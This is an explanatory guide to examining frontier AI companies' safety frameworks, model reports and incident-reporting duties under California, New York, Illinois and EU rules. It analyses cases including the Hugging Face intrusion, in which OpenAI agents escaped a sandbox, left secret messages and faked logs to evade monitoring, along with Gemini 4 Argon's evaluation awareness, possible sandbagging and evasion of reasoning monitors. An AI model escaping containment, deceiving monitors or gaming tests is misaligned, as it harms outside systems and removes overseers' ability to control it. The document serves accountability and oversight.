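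3. **Look for evidence that the safeguard was in place at release.** A description of what the company built and how well it worked in tests counts as evidence. A plan to build it does not.
4. **Note what is missing.** Look for tests that the framework promises and the model report omits, scores that nobody defines, and comparisons that switch from one older model to another.

Samadi, in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, suggests a good test of whether the third step has worked. A reader should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to a safeguard, and then to some account of the remaining risk. If one of those links is missing, the document can still be candid and useful, but the reader mostly has to trust the company's judgement.

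### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own framework. This account follows Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

The risk level is easy to find. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In effect, OpenAI was treating the model as good enough at coding to help cause significant harm, especially if automated or used at scale.

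The disagreement is over when the framework requires special safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. These are different from safeguards against a criminal who uses the model to break into a bank. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring the special safeguards for any model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said they were needed only when that risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

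OpenAI gave this reading in the safety report it published with the model. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it was clarifying what it had always meant.

The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed less than one might expect about the evidence at release. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place, and OpenAI replied that it did not need them because the model lacked long-range autonomy.

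The missing test is therefore the one for autonomy. OpenAI said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, meaning tests of related abilities, and that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But the company has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is suggestive, but a model can outperform all others and still fall short of a particular threshold. OpenAI's evidence is also inconclusive, because proxy tests can miss an ability that a model has.

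If OpenAI did release the model without the safeguards, it complied with its framework only if it is right about both the wording and the model's autonomy. If high cybersecurity risk alone triggers the requirement, OpenAI broke its framework however little autonomy the model had. If the requirement also depends on autonomy, OpenAI still broke it if the proxy tests underestimated the model's autonomy.

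Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criterion "doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Calvin has a stake in the law because his organisation, under the name Encode Justice, was one of the sponsors of SB 53, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. His reading could still be right, and anyone can check it against the text of the framework.

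The most persuasive argument in the Midas Project's complaint is that, even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework at any time, so OpenAI could have added the autonomy condition in January and accepted any criticism that followed. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

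Putting the clarification in the model report makes the framework harder to use as a check. OpenAI had to publish a revised framework and a justification if it was changing the requirement, but not if it was only explaining what the text had always meant. An examiner should compare the framework from the day before the release with the version a month later to see whether the new condition was added.

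The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the model appears to have become public since. The investigation the attorney general has announced concerns the Hugging Face attack. Nolan mentions possible fines in the millions, which would require more than one violation.

The Midas Project has shown that OpenAI's framework was unclear about when an important safeguard applied, which OpenAI largely concedes. The Midas Project has not proved a violation, which would require settling what the framework means and probably seeing the autonomy tests and the Safety Advisory Group's records. An outsider can do much of the interpretation but has very little access to the tests and records.

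### Gemini 4 Argon and its 217 pages

Google's documents for Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, are much longer than the six-page card of 2025. The model card has 14 pages, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 217. The commentator thezvi went through both and approved of pairing a short card with a long report, but he found the long report frustrating.

Even the risk level takes some work. Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops Gemini, sets Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. In April 2026 it added a second kind, Tracked Capability Levels, in an update to a post by Google DeepMind (2025). Google's summary of the Argon results, which thezvi quotes, is that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three of these levels:

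- a critical level for helping people carry out high-impact cyberattacks;
- a critical level for giving information that helps with biological weapons;
- a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning abilities that could help a model evade human oversight.

Google says only that it can't rule out that Argon is approaching a threshold, which is weaker than saying Argon has reached one. This matters for the second step because Google DeepMind's policy is to review a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are under control, before the external launch of a model that has reached a critical level. Google DeepMind also applies safeguards before a model reaches that level, so it may have treated Argon as if it had reached it. A reader has to work out whether it did, and thezvi called the layout of the threshold tables "very sloppy and confusing". The text to compare the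 tables with is version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

Google describes several layers of safeguards, including filtered training data, classifiers that screen for misuse, monitoring of the model's activity, and a team that responds to alerts. It also devotes about eight pages to how well the misuse safeguards cover dangerous requests and resist attempts to get around them, which is the right kind of evidence for the third step. But thezvi wanted more detail on how the safeguards work, and attributed its absence to trade secrets.

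The fourth step reveals the most. According to thezvi, Google often gave scores that readers had no way to interpret. Its model card gave the result of red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses, as "satisfied required launch thresholds". Without knowing the thresholds, a reader can tell only that Google considered the result acceptable.

He also found that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. The clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Suppose that Argon gives a bad answer 4% of the time, Flash 6% and Pro 2%. A company that mentions only Flash can truthfully report an improvement, even though its new model gives bad answers twice as often as Pro. An examiner can catch this by listing which older model the company used in each comparison,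 then asking for the missing figures.

None of this means Argon is especially dangerous. Thezvi thought it raised no major alarms and seemed relatively well behaved on everyday measures. Google also published more than it had before, including new assessments of whether it could lose control of its models, but some claims were still no easier to check. In OpenAI's case, a few more words in the framework would have prevented most of the argument.

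Argon also raises a question about the timing of safety documents. Google began giving the model to selected cybersecurity defenders on 30 September, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Dragan and Popa's safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), appeared on 13 October, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the model's card as "updated" that day.

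If the defenders' access counted as deployment under SB 53, the model report was due by 30 September. Access mainly for evaluation does not count. The defenders' access seems partly like evaluation, because Google was still adjusting Argon's guardrails with the help of early testers, and partly like use, because security teams presumably wanted the model to find flaws in real systems. An earlier version of the card may also have been online in September, since "updated" doesn't mean "first published". An archived copy of the page would show whether it was.

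### When a model recognises the test

A model report's reliability depends on the tests behind it, and some models can now tell when they are being tested. This ability, which researchers call evaluation awareness, can distort the results. A model might behave better during a test than it would in ordinary use. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which would make it look less capable than it is.

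According to thezvi, Argon recognises tests much more often than Google's earlier models did. He could not establish how much this affected the results, and found evidence in both directions. In one passage he quotes, the model considers hijacking a compiler, a program that turns source code into software, but decides against it, giving as its reason that it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A test that recorded only the outcome would count this as good behaviour, but the reasoning gives little assurance about what the model would do if it did not expect researchers to write about it.

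That reasoning was visible because Argon, like many recent models, works through a problem in text before it answers. Google's monitors read this text, and Google says it avoids training the model directly against the monitors because that could teach it to hide its reasoning. Thezvi reports that Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has an incentive to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks. The monitors are therefore probably more reliable on hard tasks than on easy ones.

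One of the three levels that Google could not rule out concerns stealth and situational awareness. If Argon is good at recognising its circumstances and hiding its actions, its reassuring results on other tests are less reliable. For each important test, an examiner should ask how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested, and whether the results differed when it did.

The contents list of Google's safety report is a useful place to start. In the chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, there is a heading for evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, followed by less than a page of text. The cybersecurity chapter has no such heading. Google may cover the subject elsewhere, but this is worth checking because cyberattacks are one of the areas where it could not rule out a critical level.

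### Models that the company uses itself

A company doesn't have to publish a model report while it uses a model only internally. The Hugging Face attack came out of an internal test, so a report published at a product launch would not have warned anyone about it. A company may also give its staff a less restricted version of a model than its customers get. Help Net Security noted that Google planned to release a version of Argon without cyber guardrails to its internal teams and to outside defenders.

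The quarterly internal-use summaries that large developers send to Cal OES are meant to cover this gap, though a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the agency in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal that accepts these summaries and incident reports from companies and the public.

New York is slightly stricter about dates. Its deadline is 30 days after each quarter ends, and a company that wants a different schedule has to agree on one with DIGIT.

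Even so, the summaries may arrive late. Suppose a company starts using a powerful new model internally on 4 January 2027. The quarter ends on 31 March, so the summary is due by 30 April, almost four months later. An annual filing would be much worse, but four months is a long time in this industry.

Another weak point is that SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of the risk, so a company that does little assessment can submit a very short summary. The Act also does not list what a summary must contain. However, the company's framework has to cover internal use, so Cal OES can compare the summary with it. If the company promises in its framework to do an assessment before any large internal rollout, for example, Cal OES can ask why none appears in the summary.

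The Legislature kept these filings secret because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That concern is reasonable, since a description of how a model could escape its controls might help someone who wants it to escape. But the concern hardly explains why the public can't learn whether a company filed.

SB 53 also has no provision for sending these summaries to legislators or giving them a yearly anonymised account, though it has such provisions for incident reports and employees' reports. Legislators could therefore go years without learning what the companies had told Cal OES about their most powerful unreleased models.

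When a company releases a model, officials at Cal OES can compare the public model report with the summaries the company filed while the model was still internal. Nobody outside the agency can make this check. If the public report gives a high risk level that the company never mentioned to the state during months of internal use, the company needs to explain why.

Everyone else depends on what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models. In the Argon report, Google assessed how far it has automated its own AI research, a risk that comes largely from internal use. It found no significant acceleration of the whole research process but said AI was starting to automate some parts of it. If Google can publish this much without endangering anyone, other companies can probably do the same, and an examiner can ask them to.

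### False and misleading statements

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements matters for model reports because these reports consist largely of claims about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework.

The good-faith exception applies only if the company was sincere and its statement was reasonable. An executive who sincerely believes something absurd meets only the first requirement, and one who repeats a plausible claim he knows to be false meets neither. The California State Assembly analysis lists the exception, which was not in the original bill, among the changes that narrowed the bill.

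In its reply over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". If a court later found that OpenAI had broken its framework, the attorney general could argue that this statement was misleading. OpenAI could cite its Safety Advisory Group's judgement as evidence of good faith. The dispute would then be about whether OpenAI's reading of the framework was reasonable, and Calvin's view that the text was not ambiguous would matter a great deal.

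SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not failures to follow the framework. A company that honestly misread its own promise could still face a fine, though the size depends on how severe the violation was. A complaint about a failure to follow the framework is therefore usually easier to argue than one about a misleading statement, because it doesn't require proof of what anybody believed.

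A lot of spin also falls outside the ban. Google's choice of comparisons on sycophancy might mislead a reader, but SB 53 almost certainly doesn't cover it because sycophancy is far removed from catastrophic risk. A similar choice in a chapter on cyberattacks or biological weapons could be a violation if it hid something material. Examiners with limited time should check the comparisons in those chapters first.

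## How to tell whether an incident had to be reported

Frontier AI laws require a company to report an incident to the authorities only if it falls into one of a few listed categories, and much of what a newspaper would call a rogue AI incident does not. To tell whether a company should have reported an incident, an examiner has to compare the facts with each element of those categories, then work out when the deadline started to run.

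### What counts in California, New York and Illinois

The three states define a *critical safety incident* in nearly identical words. In the California Legislature's version, it is any of these:

- **Stolen or altered weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
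- **Loss of control:** a frontier model gets out of control and causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, stolen weights and loss of control have to be reported only if someone is killed or injured. The injury doesn't have to be serious, so a broken arm would be enough. But if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, SB 53 would not require a report until the theft led to death, injury or catastrophic harm.

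That scale is the usual one, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Near misses don't count, so if a model cut the power to a hospital but the backup generators started in time, the developer would probably have nothing to report.

Deception is the only category that can apply before harm occurs, so it is the state's only source of early warning. It is also the hardest to establish, because an incident must meet every part of the definition.

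SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a second definition of "critical safety incident", which it uses to decide which employees the law protects. This definition is wider than the one for reporting. It also covers thefts of model weights that cause only property damage, and the model can be any general-purpose model, not just a frontier model. If thieves used stolen weights to do $10 million of property damage and nobody was hurt, that would be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower chapter, but the company would not have to report it.

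### What counts in Europe

The EU's AI Act uses the term *serious incident*, which covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The harm doesn't have to be physical, and the definition sets no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

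The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report these incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for the companies that signed its safety chapter. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, gives two of them. A signatory has two days to report if it knows or reasonably suspects that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. It has 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or violations of fundamental rights. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, adds a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit for a death is ten days.

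The Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list them. A company could therefore argue that it has to report a breach only if it also causes one of the listed harms. Since the Code's drafters set a deadline for serious breaches, they probably wanted companies to report them even without such harm, but the point is not settled. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents as a question that the Code leaves unanswered.

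The Code's signatories also recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, a provision meant to make companies less nervous about reporting. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, compares this to European privacy law, where telling the regulator about a data breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but cautions that nobody yet knows whether the principle will hold in practice.

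### When the clock starts

| | Deadline | The clock starts when | The report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | 15 days | the developer discovers the critical safety incident | Cal OES |
| **RAISE Act** | 72 hours | the developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that it did | DIGIT |
| **SB 315** | 72 hours | the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | the state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
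| **All three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury** | 24 hours | the developer discovers that the incident poses this risk | a suitable authority, such as the police |
| **EU Code of Practice** | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | the signatory becomes aware of the incident and its model's involvement | the AI Office |

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, so it doesn't make any other events reportable. The company must alert whichever authority can deal with the danger, which may not be the office that receives the ordinary report. Notifying both would be sensible.

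SB 53 does not define "discovering", which could matter more than the number of days it allows for reporting. Suppose an engineer reads a log on 1 March 2027 and sees that a model has been deceiving the company's monitors in a dangerous way. On 20 March, the company's lawyers conclude that this meets the definition of a critical safety incident. In Illinois, the deadline probably runs from when the engineer read the log, so the report is due on 4 March. In California, the company can argue that it discovered a "critical safety incident" only when the lawyers reached their conclusion, and report on 4 April. A court might well reject that argument because it would let a company postpone its deadline by taking longer to analyze an incident, but the wording does not rule it out.

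New York's wording has a smaller flaw. Under the New York State Legislature's text, a report is due within 72 hours of a determination "or" within 72 hours of learning the relevant facts, so a company could claim that meeting either deadline is enough. The sensible reading is that the earlier deadline applies. The National Law Review guide advises developers not to assume they can wait for an investigation to end. All three states let a company amend its report later, so companies have little excuse for delaying a report until it is perfect.

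The guide also tells staff to record when they learned the relevant facts, who assessed the event and when they decided whether to report it. An investigator should request these records first, though they may not exist. The signatories of the European Commission's Code acknowledge that by the time a company notices a serious incident, information about what led up to it may already be scattered or overwritten, so they agreed to keep track of it beforehand.

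### Hugging Face, one category at a time

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and had confined the models to an isolated environment. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

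Nobody had told the models to attack another company. OpenAI's explanation was that they thought Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test. (METR, one of the two nonprofits that OpenAI later let in to investigate, thought that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored.)

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. But Mission Local reports that the company has acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May.

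On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. As reported, he did not say which element was missing, so each category is worth checking.

No published account mentions anyone dying or being hurt, so on those accounts the incident doesn't fit SB 53's categories for stolen weights or loss of control. OpenAI had lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but under SB 53 a loss of control counts only if someone is killed or hurt.

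The damage was apparently too small for the incident to count as catastrophic harm. The incident involved two of the listed kinds of conduct, a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the damage would have had to exceed $1 billion, and nothing in the published accounts suggests a figure like that. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken any data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

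The remaining type of reportable incident is deception, which KQED overlooked when it wrote that companies need only report incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. Cal OES's conclusion about deception is debatable.

*Did the agents deceive OpenAI?* METR found that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. If OpenAI's staff or monitoring software relied on those logs, the agents deceived OpenAI. Breaking out through a software flaw is not deception in itself, and the agents used the stolen credentials to deceive Hugging Face, not OpenAI.

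The agents probably did act to subvert controls or monitoring. OpenAI could reply that they were only trying to do well on the test and that the false logs were a by-product. That reply is weak because subverting monitoring in order to do well on a test is still deliberate.

*Did it happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour?* The exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception category, so a test that injured somebody would still be reportable. It also covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer to get past its controls. KQED's claim that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running is therefore too broad.

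OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether the agents would forge their logs. It said the agents had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", as quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). By contrast, in a test that Anthropic ran in April, a researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send him a message. The model did so, and then also reached the wider internet. Even in that case, one could argue that the exclusion covers only the breakout and the message, which the test asked for, and not the wider internet access.

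SB 53 contains an instruction to construe it "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which include telling the government when dangerous new abilities emerge. Reading the exclusion for "the context of an evaluation" to cover everything that happens during any test would defeat that purpose, because companies do much of their work with unreleased models in tests. There is still a case for the broader reading, because the phrase is loose and a company that removes a model's safeguards and asks it to hack is inviting it to attack whatever security it encounters, including the developer's own.

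*Did it demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk?* This question offers the best argument for not reporting. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on an outside company while hiding some of what they were doing, and similar conduct could cause enormous damage against a different target. But the agents were pursuing a test result, and a breach that one company stopped by itself is far less serious than 50 deaths. SB 53 also does not specify the baseline from which the risk must have increased. If OpenAI already considered the models' hacking abilities very dangerous, it could say that the incident confirmed a known risk and did not increase it. On that reading, a company would have less to report the more dangerous it believed its models to be, which would be a strange result.

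Cal OES was therefore right about three of the categories and may have been right about deception, but not because the agents were taking a test. Snow gave the state's answer about two weeks before METR and Redwood Research published evidence of faked logs. The agency may have known more in private, since OpenAI said in July that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Cal OES's view is not final, because only the attorney general can sue and a court would have to interpret the definition.

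### The case for a narrow threshold

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the law's scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". There are decent reasons for limiting the law this way.

Developers constantly run tests in which models lie, cheat and try to get around restrictions, to find out what the models will do. If every such result required a filing, Cal OES, which must review every report from a developer, would receive so many that the dangerous cases would be hard to spot. Companies might also start running easier tests to avoid filing reports. And the victim of a hack may already have to report it, because California requires companies to disclose data breaches.

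These are good reasons to exclude tests that are meant to provoke deception, but not to wait for an injury before requiring a report. A model breaking into somebody else's live systems is not a routine test result. Even in a bad year for such incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have together made only a handful public, and Cal OES could read that many reports.

The narrow threshold also fits poorly with the Legislature's stated reason for wanting reports, which was to let the government monitor and respond if models developed abilities that might threaten the public. An agency that learns of a dangerous ability only after it has put someone in hospital can do little of this. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and others say that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Even OpenAI has asked the state to amend SB 53 to deal with models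 that could get past an outside company's security during training or testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### The same facts under the other laws

The result would be the same under New York and Illinois law, because both states copied California's definition. If a similar attack happened in February 2027 and nobody was hurt, the same dispute over deception would arise, with 72 hours to resolve it instead of 15 days. If all three laws had been in force and the deception category had applied, a report on the Hugging Face incident would have been due on 23 July in New York or Illinois and on 4 August in California, counting from 20 July.

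Because New York's law refers to a reasonable belief, the irregular activity in May would also matter more. If what OpenAI saw then was enough to suggest that its agents were deceiving it in a dangerous way, the time limit for reporting could have started weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI would have had the most trouble in the EU arguing that it had nothing to report. The company signed the Code, and a break-in at another company by hundreds of agents looks like a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI could not easily avoid reporting on the grounds that one of the models was unreleased, since signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development. Its better arguments would be that the breach was not "serious", or that the Act's definition requires one of the listed harms.

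Under the Code's five-day limit, a report would have been due by 25 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the duties for general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026. When the deadline passed about a week earlier, the Commission had no power to act on a missing report. The AI Office treats companies' submissions as confidential, so outsiders are unlikely to learn whether OpenAI filed one.

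### Measuring delay in the Medicare portal case

Readers can practise applying reporting deadlines to an incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI system accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government was told on 10 September.

These laws may not have applied. The New York and Illinois Acts were not in force, access to a portal does not meet California's definition of a reportable incident unless it led to an injury or involved dangerous deception, and the EU's rules do not clearly cover an Australian government website. Telling the Australian government is also not the same as filing with Cal OES or the AI Office. The laws' deadlines are still a fair standard for judging how quickly a company tells a government about such an incident.

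The total delay, from 18 June to 10 September, is 84 days. But every deadline runs from some form of awareness, and "August" could mean any day from the 1st to the 31st, so the delay has to be calculated from both dates.

| Deadline | Due if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Due if OpenAI learned on 31 August | Position on 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **24 hours** (imminent danger only) | 2 August | 1 September | 9 to 39 days late |
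| **2 days** (EU, critical infrastructure) | 3 August | 2 September | 8 to 38 days late |
| **72 hours** (New York, Illinois) | 4 August | 3 September | 7 to 37 days late |
| **5 days** (EU, cybersecurity breach) | 6 August | 5 September | 5 to 35 days late |
| **15 days** (California; EU, other serious harm) | 16 August | 15 September | between 25 days late and 5 days early |

OpenAI would have missed every deadline of five days or less, whichever day in August it found out. It would have met the 15-day deadline if it learned of the access on or after 26 August, but not if it learned earlier. The most useful question to ask the company is therefore which day it learned of the access, followed by what exactly it knew then. A company may know that an agent visited a website before it knows that the agent got in, or whose website it was.

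The table also leaves out the longest part of the delay. At least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI was aware of anything, and none of the deadlines covers that period. A company that monitors its models badly discovers incidents late, so its reporting deadlines also start late. To criticise a delay like this, an examiner has to look at the safety framework, which must describe how a large developer identifies critical safety incidents, and ask why those methods did not detect the incident for more than six weeks.

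An investigation's timeline should have separate dates for the event, the first warning sign, the moment the company linked the event to its own model, the decision on whether to report, the first contact with a government and the first public statement. Recording who supplied each date also helps. In the Hugging Face case, the victim supplied the date of the first announcement, and OpenAI supplied the date it made the connection. Only one of those companies had a reporting deadline.

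### Who can read the reports

California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from public records law. Before Cal OES shares a report with another part of government, it must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. In New York, DIGIT must consider sending reports to the attorney general, and the reports stay exempt from disclosure after another government body receives them.

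SB 53's exemption covers incident reports, but a company can still publish its own account of an incident whenever it likes, and a journalist can ask it to. It may also be worth asking Cal OES for other records, such as general guidance on how it interprets the reporting threshold. The exemption would not obviously cover these, though the agency might find another ground for refusing.

The public's main source will be the anonymised yearly summaries, which start on 1 January 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and in 2029 in Illinois. The New York and Illinois summaries must also include any recommended changes to the law, but California does not require Cal OES to include them.

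The report will probably contain little detail, because Cal OES has to leave out names and anything that would compromise a company's trade secrets or security. It could publish an informative breakdown by type if there were 40 incidents, but if there were only two, almost any detail might identify the company, so it could publish little more than the count. SB 53 requires Cal OES to send the report to the Legislature and the Governor but not to post it online, though legislators would have little reason to withhold it.

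Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal on the Cal OES website. The form has to cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. Outsiders often won't know whether internal use was involved, and should say so if they don't. The explanation of why the incident qualifies deserves the most effort. For example, "An AI hacked a company" fits none of the categories, but "the model falsified logs that its developer used for monitoring, during a test of something else" addresses the relevant elements.

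Cal OES doesn't have to review reports from the public, and the yearly summary covers only incidents it has reviewed, so even a well-argued public report could leave no public record. Anyone who files one would benefit from keeping a dated copy, which they remain free to publish. If the company later claims that nobody could have known, the copy will show what the state was told and when.

### What silence means

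If Cal OES's first summary shows no critical safety incidents, that would not mean that 2026 was a safe year or that companies had broken the law. On Cal OES's own reading, the total would still be zero if there had been ten more attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

A company that has reported nothing may have had no incidents, had only incidents below the threshold, failed to notice one above it, or noticed one and kept quiet. Outsiders also can't rule out that the company did report and the state kept the report confidential. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed. If she is right, one would expect no reports early in 2026 even from companies that complied perfectly.

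A company's public silence is not much more informative, and a company can easily look more dangerous than others because it discloses more. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and warned that this did not mean it had never happened elsewhere. By September, Meta had disclosed an incident of its own, and the press had linked OpenAI to a hijacked German website that the company had not mentioned.

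Cal OES may eventually also lack a report because the company reported the incident to the federal government instead. Cal OES can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's, and a company could then choose to follow that rule. New York would require a copy of the federal report, but SB 53 does not.

The lack of a report is evidence that a company failed to report only if an examiner can show independently that a reportable event took place and that the company knew about it. Someone at Cal OES or the attorney general's office can then check whether a report arrived on time. Everyone else has to ask the company. A company whose agents have broken into three other businesses without hurting anyone could truthfully answer "no" to "Have you had any critical safety incidents?" It is better to ask whether any of its models has accessed an outside system without permission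 since 1 January 2026, including cases the company thinks it didn't have to report.

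## How far outside assessors can verify a company's account

An AI company writes its own safety framework, model reports and incident reports, and it chooses which tests to run and which results to mention. When it answers questions about its conduct, it is still the only source. Readers can compare the documents to check whether the company's account is consistent, but someone from outside has to examine the underlying records to find out whether it is true.

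Some outside assessors get to see much more than others, so it helps to ask the same four questions about any report they write:

- Who chose the assessor, and who paid?
- What records did the assessor see, and who selected them?
- Which questions did the terms exclude?
- Who could edit the text?

### Six days at OpenAI

The best example so far came after the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They set out their terms in unusual detail, so outsiders can answer all four questions.

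OpenAI invited the three researchers. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The pressure on the researchers probably came less from money than from METR's need for AI companies to keep giving it access. The three acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders. They say this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

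For the researchers' first two visits, OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show how common the behaviour was. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main secret message board. The researchers then picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Without a check like this, an assessor has only the company's word that the records are complete.

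The outside researchers had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not take it from the company's systems themselves. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the unreleased model that made up about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, reportedly even for its own researchers.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that the submission was malicious, and a second AI analyst suggested that the first may have made it sound too worrying. METR lists this as a limitation and says it can't rule out that the model misled it on purpose.

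### What the terms left out

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven days of that period. (In a summary for Redwood, Greenblatt (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which is closer to what the researchers read than to what OpenAI had allowed.) OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise the company's systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope.

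The two sides also agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they cooperated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. The answer slightly favours the company, because an estimated 30–40% of the test's tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, which pushed agents towards cheating.

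Besides OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the aftermath, the researchers agreed not to examine:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training;
- how far the security breach extended.

METR had asked for more in its late-July proposal for such investigations, which is described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Half of the proposal concerned root causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would work. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that narrower ones could get basic facts out sooner.

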